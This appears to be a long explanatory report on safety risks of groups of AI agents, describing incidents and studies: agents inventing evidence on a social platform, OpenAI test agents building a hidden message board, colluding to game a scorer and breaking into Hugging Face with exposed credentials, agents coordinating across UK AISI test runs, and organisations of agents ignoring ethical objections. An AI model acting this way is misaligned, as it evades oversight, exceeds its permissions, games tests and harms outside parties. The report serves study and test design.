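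False claims spread on the platform too. The researchers got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that wrote it, and some agents invented evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its comment received more downvotes than upvotes. In another test, three fake accounts vouched for each other's story about an audit. Many agents checked with accounts that the attacker controlled and then handed over information. Some refused, and one objected that several accounts agreeing with each other did not count as a credential.

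Agents also passed on caution. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research credits the manifesto with improving resistance, which is plausible, but the team reports no comparison with a similar network that lacked it. A developer could test whether a single agent complies with the forwarded message, so the team goes too far in claiming that tests of isolated agents can't reproduce any of these attacks. The long exchange of invented evidence is harder to predict this way, because each comment responded to what other agents had written.

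### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they found each other through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used it as a message board. No human told them to communicate or to attack anyone.

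The table combines the two detailed accounts. The first is OpenAI's own technical report, published in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the second. It gives the findings of two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who worked together at OpenAI for six days.

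| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 13 May | Other agents begin to find such notes, which grow into a message board |
| 27 June | Staff link unusual traffic to agents using an improvised message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service fail; OpenAI replaces it, which erases the board |
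| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the break-in and discloses it |

The agents in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

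Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, found the board and pooled their efforts. Within hours, they could produce answers that would have passed. They held back because a published paper about the test had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI made no such check, so the agents could have had full marks without any of what followed. The false belief spread by both of Anderson's routes, since the agents took it from the same paper and then repeated it to each other.

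Agents on the board later spent much of their effort trying to deceive this imagined scorer. This led to the attack, because agents hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI instead says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time by motive. It classified about 60 per cent as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap.

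### Cooperation, not competition

The agents in the incident cooperated, even though each had its own task and gained nothing directly when another passed. They shared discoveries freely and seldom tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Under the classification by Hammond and colleagues, this is collusion, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. The incident is therefore not evidence that rival agents sabotage each other.

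Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Certain experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them but were useful to the others, so long-running agents recruited agents with little time left. One recruit, however, still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. It had already seen an answer that it believed would disqualify it, and after other agents pressed it, it concluded that the "sacrifice" was rational.

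One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often divided the work further. Agents developed rules for announcing plans, putting work on hold and vetoing each other's actions. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

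Most agents that noticed a problem carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under a pretext, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

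### How much the message board mattered

On 11 July, participation in the attack rose within hours from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure should not be used as the adoption rate for agents in general, because most of the agents on the board were already trying to cheat. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Anderson makes the same point and adds that such agents may have been easier to influence because the group's behaviour justified what they were already doing.

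The board's early growth also suggests that agents more likely found it separately, while searching the same service for a way out of the same difficulty, than through each other. After three hours, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. If agents had recruited each other, they would probably have joined at an increasing rate. Numbers probably rose later as OpenAI launched more agents. If the "tens of thousands" of agents that OpenAI launched means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board.

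Some of the misconduct did not require the board. On 13 May, an agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. As far as OpenAI's account shows, it did so on its own initiative. The board seems to have made the agents more capable and let them act on a larger scale. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This judgement is reasonable, but nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks without a board, so the size of the effect is unknown.

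The independent investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

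### What survived the loss of the first board

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that OpenAI's researchers wiped the first message board without knowing it existed, and that the agents were communicating again within two days. OpenAI says, however, that some staff had identified an improvised message board on 27 June, but that the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of it or its significance.

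The agents that set up the new board came from new runs, which began when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, so they were not the group that had lost the old board. The agent that started the main board spent hours on its own task before it decided that the task was impossible and thought of asking other agents for help. It did not know about another small board that agents had started a few hours earlier. The old messages were gone, so the behaviour must have returned in some other way.

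Training is one likely explanation. OpenAI trained the research model during the period when agents could use the first board, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also still had impossible tasks and a shared service to search, which might have been enough to produce the behaviour even in a model without that training history. OpenAI reports no test that separates these two explanations.

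In the July runs, the board preserved the agents' work. On 9 July, the founder was running short of budget and passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because of some outside process, and activity fell sharply. A later wave of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted its method of signing messages.

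The behaviour in this incident could therefore persist without any agent running for long, though agents with larger budgets were more likely to join. Other agents could still find the messages after the agents that wrote them were stopped, and the model would still tend to write new messages if the old ones were erased. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from that research environment and stopped all use of the research model.

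### Coordination across separate test runs

A few days later, agents from another developer also made contact when they should have been working separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse safeguards switched off, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and does not settle how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

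According to Anderson, the institute also found that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used GitHub accounts created by other agents. The count of 19 actions doesn't show how often this happened, and Anderson considers the case less serious than OpenAI's. Still, the finding makes it less likely that the Hugging Face incident was due only to a peculiarity of one company's research model.

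If an agent in one run leaves an account or a note that agents in later runs can use, the 122 runs are not independent trials. Starting each run from a clean copy of the test environment doesn't solve this, because nobody can reset the public internet between runs.

### Whether swarms become more ambitious

A swarm is a group of agents that coordinate with each other, whether or not anyone intended it. Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and will be more dangerous for that reason. He divides the argument into formation, drift and selection, and credits its core to a post by Hu and Mallen.

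One argument about how groups of agents form is that an ambitious goal takes more computing power, skill and access than one agent has, so an agent with such a goal has more reason to recruit others. In July, agents looked for each other after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their goal was only to pass a test. Anderson expects that as agents improve, those that still get stuck will mostly be the ones with ambitious goals. That may not follow, because even a more capable agent can't open a file that doesn't exist. As long as developers accidentally set impossible tasks, agents with modest goals will keep looking for help.

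Drift would happen within a swarm, as agents' goals changed. If agents sometimes pick up new goals, those with more ambitious goals will seek more influence and try harder to spread them. Anderson calls this step more speculative and acknowledges that the July swarm stayed focused on its test. The details support his caveat. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when agents found no connection. The agents' methods did become more ambitious, and 66 of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators sorted showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. But five days is a short time to look for a change in goals.

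Removing swarms, deliberately or not, would select for those that are more persistent and better hidden. Anderson cites the erased board as an example, but new agents built the second board with much the same aim, so the erasure didn't leave a hardier group behind. The agents also didn't become noticeably more secretive towards people. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about evading automated checks but only rare and weak signs of trying to avoid human detection. Training provides better evidence of selection, since it rewarded agents for communicating in unauthorised ways, but it rewarded them for helping with assigned tasks, not for pursuing larger goals. Anderson also worries that accounts of the incident will enter the training data of future models and encourage them to form swarms, but he doesn't expect a large effect.

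All three steps depend on goals spreading easily from one agent to another, and the evidence for this is mixed. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied the spread of misaligned ideas between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. He suggests that researchers may struggle to invent messages as catchy as those that would emerge in a real swarm. He also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), who studied spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter. The threshold helps explain how such results can coexist. A precaution that cuts R from 1.2 to 0.8 looks like a complete success, but it would only slow a message with an R of 3, because R would still be 2.

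There is some evidence for formation, little for drift, and evidence for selection mainly through training. Anderson himself calls the evidence from the incident mixed, and he expects these tendencies to strengthen as agents become more capable. But a swarm can do serious harm without an ambitious goal. The agents in July wanted to pass a test, and about 700 of them broke into another company's systems hoping to learn how the test was marked.

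## What single-agent tests miss and how groups of agents are tested

OpenAI set up its July cybersecurity evaluation as tens of thousands of separate tests, but about 1,200 of the agents worked on it together. Most safety evaluations also assume that agents work separately. How much a test misses because of this assumption depends on the situations it puts an agent in.

### Behaviour outside the test

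An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A test shows how the agent acts only after the histories that occur in that test. Suppose Alder's agent bids for ten nights against a program that always bids low. A rival that can bid low or high each night could produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of bids, and this test covers only one.

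Let q be the share of the agent's real decisions that follow histories like those in the test. If the agent misbehaves at rate f after these histories and at rate g after all others, its overall rate is

qf + (1 − q)g.

The test estimates f but not g. If q is 0.9 and f is zero, the overall rate could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. A model that behaves well in one situation often behaves well in similar ones, so g may well be low, but the developer is assuming this without having measured it.

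A program that bids at random could produce all 1,024 sequences, but its bids wouldn't depend on what Alder's agent did. Birch's agent might bid high on Tuesday because Alder's agent bid high on Monday. Alder's agent can learn that a threat works only from a rival that responds to threats. The value of q also depends on the rival. If Birch switches to a newer model, Alder's agent may face histories that never came up in its test, so the old result can be out of date even though nobody has changed Alder's agent.

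### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

A mathematical result about corrigibility shows that a safety property can hold for every agent and still fail for the group. The result builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which studies an agent that can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Suppose an order is equally likely to gain Alder 1,000 dollars or lose it 800. Placing the order without asking is worth 100 dollars on average, and switching off is worth nothing. A manager who knows which it is will approve only a good order, so waiting is worth 500 dollars on average. Waiting is still the agent's best option if the manager chooses wrongly less than about 44 per cent of the time.

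*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this model to several agents. In the paper, an agent is individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by its other options.

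In one example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it or ask the manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the profit is the weighted average of what each would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 units of profit and the other to lose 0.48, but is quite unsure of both estimates. The manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes, and would approve a single campaign worth one unit only about 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the profit each agent expects for the firm.

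| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's estimate and the second is agent 2's. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But agent 1 does better by launching whether agent 2 launches or waits, and once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. So both launch and expect −0.10 and 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited. If an agent waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent can prevent this by launching its own.

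The example is finely balanced. Let μ be the profit an agent expects from its own campaign, σ the standard deviation of that estimate, and β a measure of how often the manager makes mistakes. An agent on its own waits if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so agents that expect 0.48 are only just corrigible to begin with.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that any number of individually corrigible agents will form a corrigible group if the profit from two actions is the sum of their separate profits. They call this case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. If the other agent launches, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would now add 0.55, which is above the limit, so it would no longer wait. But an agent that expects 0.1 would add only 0.25 and would still wait. The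 theorem therefore shows that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but not how often real agents would.

The result also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager never made any, waiting would be at least as good as launching, no matter what the other agent did. The agents must be able to launch without permission, which a firm could prevent. In the model, they choose at the same time and can't communicate, although communication might help them agree to wait.

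A similar problem can arise between rivals. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose cyber-defence agents can respond to a threat at once or wait for approval. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both agents wait and 3 if both act. If only one agent acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. As in the security dilemma described earlier, both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the group counts as incorrigible. This standard is strict, since even a pair that always waited in practice would fail it.

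### Organisations less ethical than their members

Language models may not weigh payoffs this way, so experiments are a better guide to how real agents behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks to single agents and to organisations of several agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a consultant's proposal for a client. The team based these tasks on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to build a news recommender that could gain views by promoting false stories, and a hospital system that could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

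With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. The researchers scored the ethics of the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7, using the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. This was partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the organisations' work less ethical.

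The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent divided each job, and agents working on narrow parts, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics. A single agent saw the whole proposal. Some agents in the organisations objected by email, but the others ignored them and left them out of later emails.

A refusal is less effective in a group when the other agents can work around it. Suppose each agent has a 60 per cent chance of refusing an unethical project. A single agent stops the project 60 per cent of the time. A group of five stops it only if all five refuse, which happens about 8 per cent of the time if they decide independently.

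Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced way to rank news stories approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

The table shows how much higher single agents scored on ethics than groups of agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Opus 4.5, the difference was close to zero in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
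|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen the improvement but not the gap.

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Safety training for single agents can therefore carry over to groups, but developers can't count on it. All the organisations in this study had a shared goal, so the results don't show how rivals would behave.

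### What a better single-agent test could find

Much of this misconduct still comes from one agent's poor judgement. A developer could show a single agent a plan to spread misinformation and see whether it approves. The developer could also test whether Alder's agent resorts to sabotage when a simulated rival keeps cancelling Alder's orders. If such tests work, group tests may be an expensive way to find the same faults. Anderson concedes that single-agent tests might in theory elicit the same behaviour.

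This objection is correct about individual decisions. A developer who could give an agent any written history of prior events could measure g as well as f. But the developer would have to know which histories to write. Before July, few people would have thought to test whether an agent would give up its own chance of passing an evaluation to help other agents on a message board.

A simulated rival also gives little information about outcomes that depend on several agents at once, such as escalation, congestion and correlated mistakes. Anderson adds that single-agent tests can't show how a swarm would evolve or what it could do.

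Developers can combine the two kinds of test. They could run groups of agents to find which histories lead to harm, then replay those histories to a single agent hundreds of times to measure how often it makes the harmful choice. The replays would take much less compute than more group runs.

### What groups can accomplish

Developers also test whether agents can perform dangerous tasks, and a group may be able to do things that one agent can't. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each where to search.

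With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million). But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the group's flaws were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within the core code. Counting only half of its flaws, the group would still have found about 5 per million tokens, but the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance.

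The group's advantage may therefore have come mostly from being free to choose where to search, a freedom a single agent could also have. Still, only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found some that the other missed. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, because many agents can act before defenders respond and can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

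Groups can also do worse than their members, as in Anthropic's hidden profile experiment, where a single agent with all the facts easily beat most groups. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 41 open models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that progress on ordinary tasks doesn't bring equal progress in the skills that groups need. For versions of Alibaba's Qwen with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on tasks such as maths and coding rose from 23 to 64 per cent between the first and third generations. Accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs and emotions rose only from 44 to 55 per cent. On questions about coordination, models of this size mostly stayed between 20 and 35 per cent. The researchers put written questions to one model at a time, so the results measure what models know about interaction better than how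 well they interact.

### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HARMBENCH* is the largest of these tests on safety in strategic situations, with 1,535 short scenarios. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn risks from a public catalogue of AI risks into high-stakes two-player games, such as one in which a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. Each player has two options. The score is the share of cases in which the players' choices produce the highest combined payoff. The table gives the average for 15 models.

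| Game | The players' problem | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays most, but only if both cooperate | 57% |
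| Coordination | Both gain by making the same choice | 80% |
| No conflict | The same outcome is best for both | 100% |

The weighted average was 61 per cent. In the battle of the sexes, the models did about as well as two players tossing coins would. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 87 per cent, and Qwen3 30B the lowest, 33 per cent. More capable models didn't consistently do better. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81 per cent, for example, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 63 per cent.

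GT-HarmBench uses two-player games but still resembles a single-agent test. Each player chooses once, without exchanging messages or seeing the other's move, so Cobben and colleagues could work out the outcome by combining separate answers. The main scores come from each model playing against itself, and pairing different models lowered them by 6 points on average. Because players never respond to each other's moves, the benchmark can't test whether an agent would retaliate, forgive or form an alliance.

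The score also counts only the two players' payoffs. If Alder's and Birch's agents both bid low in the earlier auction, they would get a perfect score, even though the wholesaler would call them a cartel.

The results depend on how the scenarios are written. Adding the payoffs as explicit numbers lowered the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 points. When the story was removed, leaving only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. In the coordination game, putting the options in random order lowered the score by about 10 points, so part of the models' success came from choosing whichever option was listed first.

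The team also added descriptions of institutions to the prompts for six models. A trusted mediator who recommends a move to each side raised the overall score by 31 points. Non-binding messages and binding contracts also raised it on average, but in the game of chicken they made it more common for neither side to give way. The share of games with that outcome rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models often went ahead when they expected the other side to give way.

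### What system cards include

Developers publish few results from group tests. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic tests of group capability in the Claude Opus 5 card. Monitoring ordinary use can add evidence, such as the conflict among maths agents in the Mythos 5 card, but it finds problems only after they occur. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in method that hold back other safety controls.

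Developers also lack an agreed set of single-agent tests to build on. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and random rankings would agree at least that well 94 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks cover different risks, but the model ranked safest on one may not be ranked safest on another.

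### Why group tests are difficult

There are too many possible groups to test them all. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a group may include several copies of the same model. Running each group 100 times, for four hours each time, would take about 800,000 hours. If each model's role also matters, there are 100,000 combinations. Testing only pairs, and ignoring roles, reduces the number to 55, but a pair can't show two agents forming an alliance against a third. Hu and colleagues note that interactive tests also need many steps and repeated trials, which is one reason researchers prefer sets of questions.

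Testers can easily overestimate how much evidence they have. Agents in one group influence each other, so a run with 45 agents counts as only one observation. If 20 such runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence.

Some effects, such as rare errors and mistakes stored in memory, also take time to appear. A simulation can fit a month of bidding into a few hours, but it won't include outside events, such as a manager returning from holiday and changing the budget, unless someone writes them in.

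Simulated rivals may also be unrealistic. Alder usually can't test against Birch's agent, so it has to use another model and guess Birch's instructions. A stand-in that is too cooperative will make Alder's agent look safer than it is, while one that is too hostile may provoke behaviour that would rarely occur in the market.

Models may behave better if they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues used a separate model to check ten models' reasoning for signs that they had recognised the test and changed their behaviour. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of samples on average, and in no more than 2 per cent for any model. This check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Groups make the problem worse because agents can share their suspicions. If each of 45 agents has an independent 2 per cent chance of recognising a test, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least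 one will, and it could tell the others on a shared forum.

### A test for two rival purchasing agents

Suppose Alder wants to know whether competition with Birch would make its purchasing agent misbehave. A tester builds a mock ordering site that releases 100 gear sets on each of 30 simulated nights. The agents can place bids, reserve stock, send messages and report other buyers for fraud. They keep their memory from night to night, and the system has no connection to the internet.

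Before the first run, the tester defines misconduct as specific acts that the site's logs can confirm, such as reserving more stock than the company needs, filing a false fraud report or agreeing on bids with a rival. The tester then runs Alder's agent in four versions of the market.

| Version | Rival | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A program that always bids low | Whether the agent misbehaves without provocation |
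| Replay | A recording of a live rival from another run | Whether it misbehaves when a rival provokes it |
| Live, same model | A second copy of the model, working for Birch | Whether the agents' responses to each other make matters worse |
| Live, different model | Another developer's model, working for Birch | Whether the result depends on the choice of rival |

The replay separates the effect of provocation from the effect of interaction. Alder's agent faces the same bids, reservations and complaints that a live rival made in an earlier run, but nothing it does can change them. Suppose misconduct occurs in 5 per cent of runs with the fixed program, 8 per cent with the replay and 25 per cent with a live copy. Most of the increase comes from the agents' responses to each other, and tests with scripted rivals would have missed it. If the replay also produced misconduct in 25 per cent of runs,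 the main problem would be how Alder's agent reacts to provocation, and Alder could work on that with cheaper single-agent tests.

In the replay, the recorded rival may retaliate for something that Alder's agent hasn't done in the current run, which could confuse the agent or reveal that it is being tested. The tester can reduce this problem by also comparing behaviour on the early nights, before the two histories diverge much.

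The tester needs about 76 runs of each version, or about 300 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 5 to 20 per cent. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take about 435 runs of each version. A small company might do only the 300 runs and accept the risk of missing a smaller rise.

The tester can check for collusion by repeating the live runs without messages and comparing how much Alder, Birch and the wholesaler earn. If both buyers keep paying low prices, they may be colluding even though the logs contain no agreement. The tester would then need to check how each agent responds when the other raises its bid.

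The same runs can test corrigibility. On night 20, Alder's manager sends Alder's agent a signed order to stop bidding. In half of the live runs, Birch's manager sends Birch's agent the same order. If Alder's agent obeys almost every time against the fixed program but less often against a live rival, competition has made it less corrigible. If it obeys mainly when Birch's agent has also stopped, the two managers may need to coordinate their orders.

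Alder could keep the recordings and replay them to each new version of its own agent. It would need new live runs whenever Birch changed its agent, and it would rely on Birch to report those changes.

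## Rules, infrastructure and responsibility for competing agents

If such a test shows that Alder's agent files false fraud reports, Alder can rewrite the agent's instructions or take away its access to the complaints form. Alder can't do either to Birch's agent. The wholesaler can set rules for both agents, but only on its own site. Reid and colleagues identify who can apply each control. They find that as agents meet on wider networks, control passes from the company that deploys an agent to shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

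### Controls within one company

Suppose Alder runs two agents that can both edit its ordering program. The purchasing agent, told to prevent shortages, sets the program to keep 200 gear sets in stock. The inventory agent, told to cut storage costs, changes the figure to 50. The purchasing agent changes it back, and within an hour each agent is running a script that undoes the other's edits.

An exclusive lock lets only one agent edit at a time. Before editing, an agent requests the lock from a lock service, which refuses all other agents until the holder releases it. A holder that crashes would never release the lock, so the service usually grants it for a limited time, say ten minutes. A slow agent might then finish its edit after its time has run out and overwrite the next holder's work. To prevent this, the service numbers the grants in order. Once the ordering program has received an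 edit under grant 8, it rejects any edit under grant 7.

The program has to check these numbers, because a lock like the claim files described earlier stops only the agents that respect it. A lock also doesn't settle which figure is right. If the two agents alternated every ten minutes, they could change the figure 144 times a day without breaking the rules.

| Control | Effect on this conflict | What it leaves unsolved |
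|---|---|---|
| Exclusive lock | Stops simultaneous edits | The agents reverse each other in turn |
| Narrow permissions: only one agent may change the figure | Prevents the contest over the program | The other agent misses its target and may look for another way to reach it |
| Request quota, such as four edits a day | Slows the contest | The figure still changes |
| Spending limit | Caps the cost of orders placed at the wrong figure | The edits continue |
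| Expiry time | Ends the scripts when the agents' credentials run out | The edits continue until then |
| Referral to a person | Settles the figure, if the agents stop and wait | Someone has to be available |

Only narrow permissions would have prevented the contest from starting, and only referral would have settled the disagreement behind it. Alder wrote both instructions, so it could also remove the cause by giving the two agents one target, such as the lowest combined cost of storage and shortages.

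Each control has a drawback. An agent that can't edit the program also can't repair it if it fails overnight. Limits on single agents offer little protection against errors that many agents share. If Alder runs 30 agents that may each spend 2,000 dollars a night, one shared mistake can cost 60,000 dollars, so Alder also needs a limit for the whole group.

Credentials that expire limit how long a forgotten agent can keep running. If credentials last 30 days and only a named employee can renew them, an agent whose owner leaves the company will run for about 15 more days on average. A company that renews credentials automatically to avoid interruptions loses this protection.

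Referring decisions to people uses up their attention. If 100 agents each refer one decision a day to a manager, and each decision takes five minutes to review, the manager spends more than eight hours a day on approvals and will probably start to skim them. Reid and colleagues list this kind of overloaded oversight among the failures of multi-agent systems. Alder could refer only the decisions that justify the time. If a review costs 5 dollars and would stop an 800-dollar mistake, it is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 0.6 per cent.

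### A mediator for deadlocked agents

Another agent can sometimes do part of the manager's work. Huang and colleagues gave three agents ten rounds to plan a cultural festival, each representing a community with different norms. The first wanted a large performance at midday. The second required absolute silence at midday and bare feet in sacred areas. The third insisted on shoes for safety.

After each round, a fourth agent summarised the positions, listed the conflicts and scored the group's progress from 0 to 10. A score of 8 counted as convergence. The six runs had the same setup, except that in three of them this agent's prompt also included an instruction to propose compromises, such as rescheduling the performance or installing flooring that made shoes unnecessary.

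Without these proposals, one run occasionally scored above 8 from the seventh round onward, and the other two stayed near 5. With them, all three runs improved within two or three rounds and then scored mostly between 9 and 10.

The agent that proposed the compromises also scored them, and its score was the only measure of success. A separate judge might have given lower scores. Each version was also run only three times. If mediation had no effect, the runs that converged would still divide this way by chance about one time in five, although the gap in scores is wider than one would expect from that count alone.

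The festival also had room for compromise, since a performance can move to the evening. A mediator would have been less useful to the agents that Anthropic told to migrate the same backend to three different languages. It could have arranged a truce, but only someone with authority over the backend could have chosen the language.

### Changing the rules of a game

GT-HarmBench is a larger test of similar ideas. Cobben and colleagues tried five institutions: the mediator, messages and binding contracts described earlier, contracts with penalties, and payments between the players. They wrote each one in four styles, from conversational to heavily moral.

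Without any institution, the six models in this test reached the best joint outcome in 62 per cent of cases. All five institutions raised that figure on average, though binding contracts added only 3 percentage points, about a tenth as much as the mediator. The effect also varied by model, averaging 31 points across the institutions for DeepSeek V3.2 but only 4 for GPT-5 Mini.

Binding contracts helped little, partly because they made mutual disasters more common in the game of chicken. An agreement that commits one side to caution can therefore encourage the other to act recklessly.

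The institutions existed only as text in the prompt, with no one mediating the game or collecting penalties, so the experiment measured how models respond to a description of an institution. The mediator's large effect may mostly show that models follow advice from a source the prompt calls trusted, and a biased mediator might steer them just as easily.

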